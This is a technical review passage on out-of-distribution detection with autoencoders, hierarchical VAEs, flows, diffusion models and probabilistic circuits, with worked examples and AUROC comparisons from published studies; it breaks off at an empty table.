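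We want a hidden reconstruction at layer i, which we would get by decoding the code only as far back as that layer. This requires a decoder whose layers undo the encoder's layers one at a time. Suppose such a decoder exists and has the same final output as the real one. It decodes the code to rᵢ at layer i, then decodes rᵢ the rest of the way to x̂. Since those remaining steps undo encoder layers i to 1, feeding x̂ forward through layers 1 to i must return rᵢ. That forward pass also gives ĥᵢ, so rᵢ equals ĥᵢ and can be computed without building the special decoder.

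The derivation assumes that reconstructing a reconstruction leaves it unchanged, and that the special decoder exists for the codes of reconstructions. Yoon and colleagues argue that neural networks are flexible enough to approximate such a decoder. To apply the result to an arbitrary input, we also need that input's code to match the code of some reconstruction.

At the code layer there is nothing to decode, so r_ℓ is the code of x. If these assumptions hold exactly, r_ℓ equals ĥ_ℓ, so x and x̂ have the same code whether x is normal or OOD, and comparing them at this last layer gives no information about novelty. A real autoencoder satisfies the assumptions only roughly, so the codes do differ. That difference may still be useful, but the derivation doesn't explain why it would be.

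### SAP and NAP

The simpler of RaPP's two scores, simple aggregation along a pathway (SAP), adds up the squared differences:

SAP(x) = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖²

The sum runs from i = 0 to ℓ, with h₀ = x and ĥ₀ = x̂, so its first term is the ordinary squared reconstruction error.

A small invented autoencoder with two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows how the other terms can help. The first encoder layer computes their sum s = x₁ + x₂ and an edge signal e = 10 · max(0, x₁ − x₂). The second layer computes the code z = s + 0.1e. The decoder sets both pixels to z/2 − 0.05, so it can't reproduce an edge.

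| | Normal input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels x | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Squared pixel error | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| First layer (s, e) for x | (1.0, 0) | (1.0, 1.0) |
| First layer (s, e) for x̂ | (0.9, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
| Squared difference, first layer | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Codes of x and x̂ | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.1 and 1.0 |
| Squared difference, codes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
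| SAP | 0.025 | 1.015 |

The pixel errors are equally small, but the OOD input's SAP is about 40 times larger because its reconstruction has lost the edge. (This autoencoder darkens the image at every pass, which violates the first assumption. The scores can be computed anyway.)

SAP treats all differences alike, so a layer with large activations can dominate the sum and correlated units count several times over. Normalised aggregation along a pathway (NAP) corrects for both. Let d(x) be one long vector containing all the differences hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x), and let μ be its mean over the n training inputs. Put the vectors d(x) − μ for the training inputs into the rows of a matrix D and compute its singular value decomposition, D = UΣVᵀ. Then

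NAP(x) = ‖(d(x) − μ)ᵀ V Σ⁻¹‖²

The training differences are uncorrelated along the columns of V, and the entries of Σ measure how much they vary along each column. The covariance matrix of the differences is VΣ²Vᵀ/n, so NAP is the squared Mahalanobis distance of d(x) from μ, divided by n. Dividing by n doesn't change how inputs are ranked.

Suppose two uncorrelated units have differences with mean 0 and standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. An input with differences (5, 0) has an SAP of 25 but a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 1. An input with differences (0, 0.5) has an SAP of 0.25 but a squared distance of 25. The second input is far more unusual, but only NAP gives it the higher score.

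Dividing by Σ can also cause problems when a direction barely varies in the training data, because that direction gets a very large weight. If a direction doesn't vary at all, the formula is undefined. Implementers have to drop such directions or set a minimum for the singular values.

### What the original experiments found

Yoon and colleagues tested RaPP on a plain autoencoder, a VAE and an adversarial autoencoder (AAE), which uses a second network instead of the KL term to push its codes towards the prior. Each encoder and decoder had ten layers. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST and eight tabular datasets on subjects such as milling machines, storage failures and hazardous asteroids.

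Where a dataset had several classes and no labelled anomalies, they made their own OOD data in two ways. Either one class was normal and all the others were OOD, or one class was OOD and all the others were normal. They repeated this for every class and averaged the AUROCs. Some results for the plain autoencoder are below, along with the average over all 15 tests:

| Test | Reconstruction error | SAP | NAP |
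|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one normal digit | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| MNIST, nine normal digits | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.899 |
| FashionMNIST, one normal class | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.933 |
| FashionMNIST, nine normal classes | 0.712 | 0.725 | 0.734 |
| Steel defects, one normal class | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.845 |
| Steel defects, one OOD class | 0.596 | 0.603 | 0.714 |
| Storage failures | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.627 |
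| Average of 15 tests | 0.720 | 0.732 | 0.776 |

On MNIST, RaPP helps much more when the normal data are varied. When only one digit counts as normal, reconstruction error already works well, so there is little room for improvement.

The averages for the VAE are 0.667 for reconstruction error, 0.650 for SAP and 0.752 for NAP, and those for the AAE are 0.754, 0.759 and 0.776. Across all three models, NAP beats reconstruction error in 41 of 45 comparisons, but SAP does so in only 20. Comparing hidden layers without normalising the differences therefore gives no consistent improvement over reconstruction error on these data. The experiments lack a control that normalises pixel error in the same way as NAP, which would show how much of the gain depends on the hidden layers.

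There is some evidence that the hidden layers matter. For the two image sets, Yoon and colleagues left the pixel error out of SAP and NAP, so the plain autoencoder's rise from 0.825 to 0.881 on MNIST comes from the hidden layers alone, without any normalisation. NAP also generally improved on MNIST as they included more layers. The layers near the input were more useful than those near the code, as we'd expect if the differences shrink towards zero at the code.

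When the digit 1 was the OOD class, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.367, compared with 0.978 when the digit 0 was. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a 1 is simple enough for the other digits to contain its features, so the autoencoder reconstructs it well without having seen one. NAP still separated the 1s clearly from the other digits.

Averaging over classes can hide reversals like this one. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) held out each class in turn and ran three standard outlier detectors on pixels and on VAE codes. On FashionMNIST, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 3% of cases with pixels and 23% with codes. On CIFAR-10, it fell below 0.5 in 43% of cases with pixels and 50% with codes, because the held-out class often overlapped with the normal ones. The paper didn't test RaPP, but its results suggest that RaPP's success on digits and clothing may not carry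 over to photographs.

A public reimplementation, run only on MNIST, partly reproduces the findings. With a plain autoencoder, the AUROC was 0.859 for reconstruction error, 0.908 for SAP and 0.916 for NAP. With a VAE, it was 0.880 for reconstruction error, 0.930 for SAP and 0.873 for NAP. In the original experiment, NAP did better than SAP with a VAE (0.927 against 0.907). Badly behaved small singular values could explain the discrepancy, though nobody seems to have checked. A builder who can't test on OOD data therefore has no reliable basis for preferring NAP with a VAE.

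### Training the codes to match

Shin and Kim (2020), in *Extended Autoencoder for Novelty Detection with Reconstruction along Projection Pathway*, argue that RaPP's derivation requires an autoencoder to reconstruct its inputs perfectly, which a real one can't do. (The derivation requires this only for inputs that are themselves reconstructions.) They change the training so that a normal input x and its reconstruction x̂ get similar codes. A discriminator network learns to tell the codes of inputs from the codes of reconstructions, and the decoder learns to produce reconstructions that fool it. They hope the differences will stay large for OOD inputs, which aren't used in training.

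The discriminator receives one code at a time, so this training makes the two sets of codes similar as a whole but doesn't directly force each reconstruction to have the same code as its input.

The gains were small. The best extended model beat the best standard one on five of the eight tabular datasets, tied on one and lost on two. The largest gain was 0.022, on robot malfunctions, where the standard deviation between runs was about 0.05. The other gains were also no larger than their standard deviations.

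Network depth mattered far more. On one of the milling datasets, a standard autoencoder's AUROC fell from 0.829 with four hidden layers to 0.643 with ten, the depth used in the main experiments. On the other milling dataset, depth made almost no difference. Adding hidden layers gives RaPP more to compare, but evidently doesn't always improve detection.

The extended models learned faster on images. After two epochs (passes through the training data) they reached 0.966 to 0.971 on MNIST, compared with 0.970 to 0.974 for standard models after 100 epochs. However, each of their epochs took about twice as long, and standard models scored about 0.960 after only four epochs. The extended models also tended to get worse with longer training. Shin and Kim suspect mode collapse, in which the decoder maps different inputs to the same output.

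Another option is to compare x and x̂ in a different network. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction* compares them at the next-to-last layer of a discriminator trained alongside the autoencoder, because this layer should reflect the class of object in an image.

### When the reconstruction is too good

RaPP can only work if the reconstruction x̂ differs from the input x. If they are equal, the second pass repeats the first, so every hidden difference is zero.

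*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct points arbitrarily far from the normal data. A fully trained linear autoencoder projects its input onto the plane (or line) that best fits the training data, so it leaves any point already on that plane unchanged. For example, if the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the code is the average of the two coordinates, the autoencoder reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly.

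Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can behave the same way. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear. Sigmoid units level off at large inputs, which makes distant points harder to reconstruct. Even so, Bouman and Heskes found unexpectedly low reconstruction errors between two clusters of normal data.

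Similar failures occurred in convolutional autoencoders with two-dimensional codes. Decoding points across the latent space of a model trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 produced an image that resembled none of them but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47. For a model trained on 0s and 1s, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 on the training images.

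These images came from a deliberate search, so we can't infer from them how often natural OOD inputs cause the same problem. The problem also depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and the regions of low error could disappear after one epoch and return after the next. But someone building an autoencoder with only normal data can't tell from ordinary tests whether it is affected.

Comparing hidden layers is unlikely to help detect these anomalies. The errors of 0.014 and 8.47 are squared, so the 4-5-7 anomaly's reconstruction is about 25 times closer to its original than any normal image's reconstruction is to its own. A hidden layer would have to magnify the anomaly's error about 25 times as much as the error of the best-reconstructed normal image just to make the two differences equal. NAP has the same weakness, because an input with no differences gets almost the lowest possible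 score if the average difference μ is close to zero, as it should be for a well-fitted model.

A two-sided test, which also flags unusually low scores, would do better. The squared Mahalanobis distance behind NAP averages exactly r over the training data, where r is the number of directions it uses. With r = 100, normal inputs score around 100, while a perfectly reconstructed anomaly might score near 0, so the test would catch it. A two-sided test of the pixel error would also catch both MNIST anomalies. OOD inputs with errors of ordinary size are harder to detect. The hidden layers can help with these because they may show that the error has an unusual pattern. The digit 1 seems to be such a case, since its errors were low but not close to zero.

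The position of the code offers a separate check. The point (1000, 1000) has a code of 1000, far outside the normal range, and the 4-5-7 anomaly also came from outside that range, but the blend of 0 and 1 had normal codes nearby. Bouman and Heskes conclude that distances and densities in the latent space don't always work either. They recommend searching for well-reconstructed anomalies before relying on a detector, using a grid for a two-dimensional code and gradient-based optimisation for a larger one.

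*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that short feature vectors also tend to have small reconstruction errors, so it divides the error by the length of the original vector. An error of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 then becomes 0.1, while an error of 1 on a vector of length 20 becomes 0.05. The same correction would be easy to apply to each layer in SAP, but it wouldn't help when the error is zero.

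### Repeating the pass

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, decode and re-encode an input's latent code many times instead of once. The code often settles at a fixed point, called an attractor. They find the attractors for a sample of training images, then score a new input by averaging the distance from each code on its path to the nearest of these attractors.

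Unlike RaPP's scores, the latent-path score can be nonzero even when the reconstruction is perfect. Repeated decoding and encoding leaves such an input's code unchanged, but the code can still be far from every training attractor. The score would miss an anomaly whose code is close to one of these attractors.

The score achieved an AUROC between 0.910 and 0.926 on four OOD sets, using a large image model pretrained on ImageNet and 2,000 training images. A nearest-neighbour baseline ranged from 0.324 to 0.894. However, the baseline averaged over 2,000 neighbours, so it was closer to measuring the average distance from the training data than to testing whether anything similar was nearby. It might have been much more competitive with fewer neighbours.

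### Tracking engine wear

Engineers have also used RaPP to measure gradual change. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life* (Thil, Read and colleagues, 2025) applies it to C-MAPSS, a NASA collection of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. When the autoencoder is trained on healthy engines, the differences RaPP measures should grow as an engine wears out. Thil and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to estimate from these differences how long the engine had left.

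They computed SAP and NAP both over the whole encoder and at the code layer alone, which earlier work on machine monitoring had found to be better. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted remaining life for two of the four datasets, so lower is better:

| Score | One type of fault | Two types of fault |
|---|---|---|
| SAP, all encoder layers | 21.64 | 27.63 |
| SAP, code only | 18.42 | 21.66 |
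| NAP, all encoder layers | 20.67 | 16.40 |
| NAP, code only | 18.32 | 24.05 |

The code alone was better in three of the four comparisons, but the best result with two types of fault came from NAP over all layers. On MNIST, by contrast, the layers near the input were the most useful, so the best layers probably depend on the data.

Combining the scores worked better than choosing one. Adding an estimate of the model's uncertainty to SAP and NAP at the code layer reduced the error on the first dataset to 11.23, close to the best published result of 11.17. Thil and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by running the autoencoder repeatedly with random units switched off and measuring how much its reconstruction error varied. Their random forest was trained on engines whose time of failure was known, information that an unsupervised detector doesn't have.

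## Reading longer paths: hierarchical VAEs, flows and diffusion models

The autoencoders discussed so far have a single latent code between the input and its reconstruction. Hierarchical VAEs have several codes, one above another, while flows and diffusion models turn an image into noise through many small steps. A longer path gives a detector more to measure, but the builder has to decide which part to use.

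### Comparing the layers of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE has L codes, z₁ to z_L. To generate an image, the model draws the top code z_L from a standard Gaussian, draws each lower code from a distribution that depends on the code above it, and decodes z₁ into pixels. In the simplest version, the encoder works upwards from the image to z_L.

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, then gave both the same images. The early layers of the two encoders produced strongly correlated features, but the correlation fell in later layers. The researchers conclude that the lowest codes hold generic details, such as edges, which can describe many kinds of image. This would explain why VAEs reconstruct some OOD images so well. The upper codes hold less detail. When the researchers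 kept only the upper codes of a celebrity photograph and let the model generate the lower ones, sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses. When they kept fewer codes, the glasses disappeared.

Their score measures how much worse the model explains an image when it has to generate the lower codes itself. The ordinary ELBO takes every code from the encoder. Another bound, which Maaløe and colleagues introduced, takes only the codes above layer k from the encoder and generates the k lowest codes from them. If a stands for the codes above layer k, this bound is

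ELBO_k(x) = E[log p(x | z₁) + log p(a) − log q(a | x)]

and the score is the difference between the two:

LLR_k(x) = ELBO(x) − ELBO_k(x)

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. Each bound equals log p(x) minus a divergence between two distributions over codes, so subtracting one bound from the other cancels log p(x) and leaves only the divergences. A high score means the image depends heavily on low-level details that the model wouldn't have generated from the upper codes, which suggests the image is OOD.

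The choice of k matters a great deal. Subtracting the averages that Havtorn and colleagues report gives these gaps, in bits per dimension:

| Training data | Test images | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.06 | 0.16 | – |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (OOD) | 0.28 | 0.56 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 14.1 | 50.6 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (OOD) | 7.6 | 61.4 | 91.3 |

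For the CIFAR-10 model, house numbers have a larger gap than CIFAR-10 images at k = 2 and k = 3, as they should, but a smaller one at k = 1. Choosing k = 1 would therefore produce the same reversal that makes the likelihood unreliable. Havtorn and colleagues chose the k with the highest AUROC on the test data, which requires OOD examples. For practical use, they suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any of its scores differs significantly from those of normal data. This rule could also flag inputs with unusually low scores, but they didn't use it for their reported AUROCs.

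With the best k, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.268 with the ELBO to 0.964. Replacing the ELBO with a tighter bound, averaged over 250 sampled codes, raised it to 0.984. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a four-layer model reached 0.811 and a more elaborate ten-layer model, BIVA, reached 0.891. The complexity correction, which compares the likelihood with a compressed file size, scored 0.833 on the same four-layer model, so comparing layers had no advantage there.

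The score also assumes that OOD images differ from normal ones in content, so Havtorn and colleagues expect it to fail when the images differ only in low-level statistics. *Resultant* (2024) notes that the plain likelihood already separates some easier dataset pairs perfectly, so these ratios cannot improve on it there.

### Upper layers that carry no information

Comparing layers only works if the upper codes depend on the image. Hierarchical VAEs often suffer from posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives an upper code the same distribution as the prior, whatever the input.

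*Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the training objective. Averaged over the training data, the divergence term for the upper codes is the sum of the mutual information between the image and these codes and the divergence between the codes' overall distribution and the prior. The ELBO penalises both, so if the lower codes are enough to reconstruct the image, putting information in the upper codes adds a penalty and brings little benefit. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that, in linear models with two levels of codes, letting the encoder learn its own variance contributes to collapse.

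In a five-layer model trained on FashionMNIST, the top codes had collapsed, so the images generated from them mostly resembled T-shirts regardless of the input. A handwritten digit and a normal picture of a boot are both very different from a T-shirt. Both lose most of their detail when the model has to generate the lower codes, so LLR_k can no longer separate them well.

Li and colleagues change the training so that every level has to support a reconstruction. They replace the single reconstruction term in the objective with an average of L terms. For each k from 0 to L − 1, one term measures how well the model reconstructs the image from only the codes above layer k. The divergence terms stay the same.

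They also remove the need to choose k. Their adaptive likelihood ratio is

LLR_ada(x) = Σₖ wₖ (LLR_k − LLR_{k−1}),  with wₖ = log p(x | codes above k) / log p(x | codes above k − 1)

where k runs from 1 to L − 1 and LLR₀ is zero. Both log-probabilities are negative, so the weight is above 1 when removing layer k makes the reconstruction worse. Suppose the log-probability is −1,000 with all the codes, −1,100 without the lowest and −3,300 without the two lowest. The weights are then 1.1 and 3. If LLR₁ is 80 and LLR₂ is 2,200, the adaptive score is 1.1 × 80 + 3 × 2,120 = 6,448. With all weights equal to 1, the sum would simply be 2,200, the score at the highest level. The adaptive score is therefore the highest-level score with extra weight on the layers where the image loses the most detail. It doesn't skip collapsed layers, so it still depends on the improved training.

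On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a three-layer model with the new training scored 0.684 with k = 1, 0.930 with k = 2 and 0.926 with the adaptive score. With five layers, fixed values of k gave 0.927 to 0.958 and the adaptive score gave 0.942. The adaptive score came close to the best fixed k without needing OOD data to choose k.

The results on other image sets are weaker. These are AUROCs for three-layer models trained on CIFAR-10, all with the adaptive score:

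| OOD data | Standard training | BIVA | Li and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.401 | 0.601 | 0.633 |
| Flower102 (flowers) | 0.452 | 0.619 | 0.634 |
| LFWPeople (faces) | 0.425 | 0.752 | 0.830 |

The standard hierarchical VAE was worse than guessing on all four. The new training fixed this, but BIVA's different encoder had already produced most of the improvement on each.

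More information in the top code doesn't always improve detection. Williamson and colleagues estimated how much information the top code held about the image as they varied r, the size of each layer relative to the one below. For CIFAR-10, the information kept growing as r increased, but detection was best at r = 0.25, with layers of 170, 43 and 11 dimensions. The best ratio was 0.5 for MNIST and 0.75 for FashionMNIST, so a value that works for one training set can't be assumed to suit another.

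### Testing the noise at the end of a flow

A flow has no upper layers to compare, because its noise vector is as large as the image. But the flow is trained to map normal images to samples from a standard Gaussian. If it does this perfectly, any other distribution of images maps to a different distribution.

Bomatter and colleagues use a continuous flow, in which a network predicts a velocity for every point and time, and a solver follows these velocities from noise to image. They train the network by drawing a noise vector Z and an image X, picking a random point (1 − t)Z + tX on the line between them, and having the network predict X − Z there. To test a new image, they run the solver backwards and examine the noise vector it reaches.

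Their detector, Signal in the Noise, treats the entries of this one vector as a large sample. The 3,072 entries of a standard Gaussian vector are independent draws from the same one-dimensional Gaussian, so a statistician can test them much like 3,072 separate measurements. Testing the entries is a stricter check than measuring the vector's length, which worked poorly with Glow. For example, a vector whose entries are each +1 or −1 has exactly the typical length, √D for D entries, but its entries are not normally distributed.

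The Anderson–Darling statistic tests whether the entries follow a normal distribution. Sort them from smallest to largest as Z₍₁₎ to Z₍D₎, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Then

S_AD = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(Z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(Z₍D+1−i₎))]

The statistic grows when the entries have the wrong mean, spread or shape. With three entries, (−1, 0, 1) gives 0.19, (0, 0, 0) gives 1.16 and (2, 2, 2) gives 8.42.

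Sorting discards the positions of the entries, so this test can't detect a visible pattern made of ordinary values. The detector therefore also computes the vector's power spectrum, which measures how strongly the entries vary at each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean:

S_CV = σ_PSD / μ_PSD

For independent Gaussian noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so S_CV should be about 1. A repeating pattern raises S_CV by concentrating the power in a few frequencies. If all the power were in one of 3,072 frequencies, S_CV would be about 55. Doubling every entry leaves S_CV unchanged but raises S_AD, so using both statistics helps detect anomalies that either one alone would miss. To get one score, the detector converts both to ranks among held-out normal images and takes the higher rank.

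A vector can pass both tests without being ordinary noise. For example, we could rearrange a Gaussian sample so that the entries with large magnitudes are in the left half of the image and those with small magnitudes are in the right, then choose their signs at random. The values would still be normally distributed and neighbouring entries would be uncorrelated, so the vector would pass both tests even though the arrangement is plainly not random.

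The cross-dataset AUROCs come from the same flows as the comparison of likelihood repairs earlier:

| Training data → OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
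| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

Signal in the Noise scores best on five of the six pairs. The exception is SVHN against CelebA, where the plain likelihood scores 0.999 and Signal in the Noise scores 0.996, a difference that would rarely matter in practice. Unlike complexity correction and WAIC, this detector fixes the likelihood's failures and also works well where the likelihood does. Its score of 0.671 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA is still low for two image sets that people can easily tell apart.

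On the 19 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, it averages an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood, 0.69 for typicality and 0.78 for DoSE. It is especially good at detecting JPEG artefacts, scoring 0.97 against 0.65 for DoSE. Its lowest score is 0.60, on altered contrast, where typicality and DoSE reach about 0.70. It is also slightly worse than the likelihood on three of the four kinds of random noise. Of the two tests, the Anderson–Darling statistic is better at detecting changes in brightness, and the power spectrum is better at detecting motion blur and pixelation.

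The detector can raise false alarms on images with large areas of constant background, including normal CIFAR-10 images. The flow doesn't turn these areas into ordinary noise, so their outlines remain visible in the noise vector and the Anderson–Darling statistic flags them. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the U-Net architecture is the cause. Across CIFAR-10 as a whole, however, the detector's scores show little relationship with PNG file size, while likelihood, typicality and DoSE all depend strongly on it.

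### Speed and curvature in a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in images mixed with varying amounts of random noise. DDIM inversion uses the trained model to turn a clean image into noise along a deterministic path. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image x_t, and the procedure moves the image slightly in that direction.

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, measure the shape of the path. If ε(x_t, t) is the model's noise prediction at time t, its length ‖ε‖ measures the speed of the path. The change in the prediction from one step to the next, divided by the step size, approximates the curvature. The simpler version of their detector, DiffPath-1D, combines the curvature over all steps into one number:

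C(x) = √(Σₜ ‖∂ε(x_t, t)/∂t‖²)

The detector then estimates how often each value of C occurs among normal images and flags inputs with rare values, whether high or low. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, curvature had an AUROC of 0.965 and speed had 0.856. The likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 0.091.

A single number summarizing a path can miss obvious differences between images. Reversing the sign of every pixel produces a negative, whose path roughly mirrors the original's, with the same speed and curvature. DiffPath-1D therefore had an AUROC of 0.500 when distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from their negatives. DiffPath-6D replaces the single length with sums of the first, second and third powers of the entries of ε and of its rate of change. The odd powers preserve the signs, and the AUROC rose to 0.994.

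The diffusion model doesn't have to be trained on the normal data. Heng and colleagues use the same model for every task, and the normal images only determine which values of the path statistics count as typical. The table compares DiffPath-6D with likelihoods from diffusion models:

| Normal data → OOD data | Diffusion likelihood | DiffPath, ImageNet model | DiffPath, CelebA model |
|---|---|---|---|
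| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.091 | 0.856 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.574 | 0.502 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.590 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.807 | 0.998 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 0.689 | 0.850 | 0.931 |

Heng and colleagues resized the images so that OOD images couldn't be identified by differences in blur. The CelebA model's higher average comes mostly from pairs that include CelebA, the model's training distribution. The ImageNet model is a better test of the single-model idea. It does well on SVHN whether SVHN is the normal or the OOD dataset, but it can't tell CelebA from CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 is normal. An untrained network averaged 0.501, so the path statistics depend on what the model has learned. Near-OOD data remain difficult, with AUROCs below 0.6 against CIFAR-100.

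### Do OOD images reach ordinary noise?

DiffPath and Signal in the Noise rest on opposite assumptions. Heng and colleagues justify DiffPath partly by observing that their models mapped even unfamiliar images to approximately standard Gaussian noise. Signal in the Noise, by Bomatter and colleagues, requires OOD images to map to noise that is atypical of a standard Gaussian.

Bomatter and colleagues attribute the difference to their flow being deterministic and invertible, whereas diffusion models are stochastic. That can't be the whole explanation, because DiffPath also follows a deterministic path, which would be invertible if the solver took infinitely small steps.

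The theory favours Bomatter and colleagues. An invertible map preserves the KL divergence between two distributions, so if one model maps both normal and OOD images to noise, the two sets of noise vectors differ by the same KL divergence as the images and can't both be standard Gaussian. Heng and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it gives each distribution its own diffusion process, with its own noise predictions. It expresses the divergence between the image distributions as the accumulated difference between those predictions, plus a final term that vanishes if both processes end in Gaussian noise. Their detector, however, uses a single model for both distributions.

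Noise described as "approximately Gaussian" can still differ measurably from Gaussian noise. Heng and colleagues judged the noise by eye, and they mention that features of the original image sometimes remain visible. Noise with smaller departures could look ordinary and still easily fail a statistical test. For example, if every entry of a 3,072-dimensional noise vector were too high by 0.05, nobody would see the difference. But the average of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so the shift would be almost three standard deviations.

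DiffPath also doesn't need its assumption to hold. Its score comes from the path's speed and curvature, which can differ between normal and OOD images whether or not the endpoints do. If OOD images ended in unusual noise, Heng and colleagues' argument would be less exact, but the detector would work just as before. The argument is only a loose guide. In their example with two Gaussian distributions, speed and curvature are proportional to each mean's distance from the origin, so means at (5, 0) and (0, 5) would give identical statistics despite being far apart.

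The more useful measurement probably depends on the type of model. Flow matching, the training method that Bomatter and colleagues use, is based on straight lines between noise and images. On a perfectly straight path at constant speed, the velocity is always the image minus the noise, so the path contains no information beyond its two ends. Real paths will bend, but there may be little curvature to measure. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) reports that flow-matching models without extra regularisation send OOD inputs along straight paths that look just like those of valid data. In the same paper, DiffPath-6D achieved AUROCs from 0.929 to 0.993 on diffusion models trained from scratch on scientific data.

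This suggests testing the final noise of a flow-matching model and the shape of the path in a diffusion model. Nobody seems to have run both detectors on the same model. Doing so would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the statistics.

### Several statistics at every noise level

DiffPath adds its measurements over the whole path, so a large value early on can compensate for a small one later. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the noise levels separate. Their method, DISC, adds a known amount of random noise σ to an image x to get x_σ, has the diffusion model denoise it to D_σ(x_σ), and compares the two with M different measures of distance:

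φ_{σ,m}(x) = d_m(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ)),  m = 1, …, M

With N noise levels and M measures, each image gets a vector of N × M numbers. The measures include the squared pixel error, a perceptual distance computed by another neural network, the similarity of local structure, and differences in texture and frequency content. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, learns from normal images which vectors are typical.

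Jaziri and colleagues want to use the vector to detect OOD inputs and also identify what kind they are. A hospital might denoise a corrupted scan but send a scan of the wrong organ back to the ward, and it can't decide which to do from a single abnormality score. They extend Zhang and colleagues' proof about the limits of such scores to show that two different OOD distributions can both produce exactly the same scores as the normal data. The same construction would also apply to a vector of scores, unless the vector completely determines the image.

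DISC is good at ordinary OOD detection but not always the best. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, its AUROC averaged 0.826 over five OOD sets. A diffusion model's reconstruction error averaged 0.753, and Mahalanobis distance in a classifier, which needs labels, averaged 0.842. With ImageNet as normal data, DISC scored highest at 0.740, and the best classifier-based detector scored 0.653.

DISC's advantage is clearer when identifying the kind of OOD data. On ImageNet, a small network trained on labelled examples of each kind was right 62% of the time using DISC's vector, compared with 34% using the combined scores of ten standard detectors. On CIFAR-10, the ten scores did almost as well as DISC (70.8% compared with 71.3%), so combining several simple detectors may be enough for some datasets. This test also requires labelled OOD examples, which aren't available in unsupervised detection.

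### Likelihoods inside a probabilistic circuit

A probabilistic circuit gives exact probabilities for its internal states, which all these models only approximate or don't give at all. It is a network of simple distributions in which input nodes describe single variables, product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages. Every node is itself a probability distribution over some of the variables, and the top node, or root, gives the likelihood of the whole input.

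Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep a vector of likelihoods from many nodes instead of only the root likelihood. This vector can distinguish inputs that have the same root likelihood. For example, in a circuit with two independent yes-or-no variables, each "yes" with probability 0.8, the inputs (yes, no) and (no, yes) both have a root likelihood of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the two input nodes give 0.8 and 0.2 for the first input and 0.2 and 0.8 for the second.

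Their detector judges batches. It averages the vectors of all T inputs in a batch and measures the distance Δ between this average and the average expected under the circuit. The circuit's structure allows an exact calculation of the expected average and of the covariance matrix Σ, so the method needs no calibration set. It flags the batch if Δ exceeds approximately

τ = √( tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) · √(2 tr(Σ²)) )

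Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and z is 1.64 for a target false positive rate of 5%.

The table gives average detection rates on five tabular datasets at that target, with one class as normal and the others as OOD:

| Batch size | All selected nodes | Root likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
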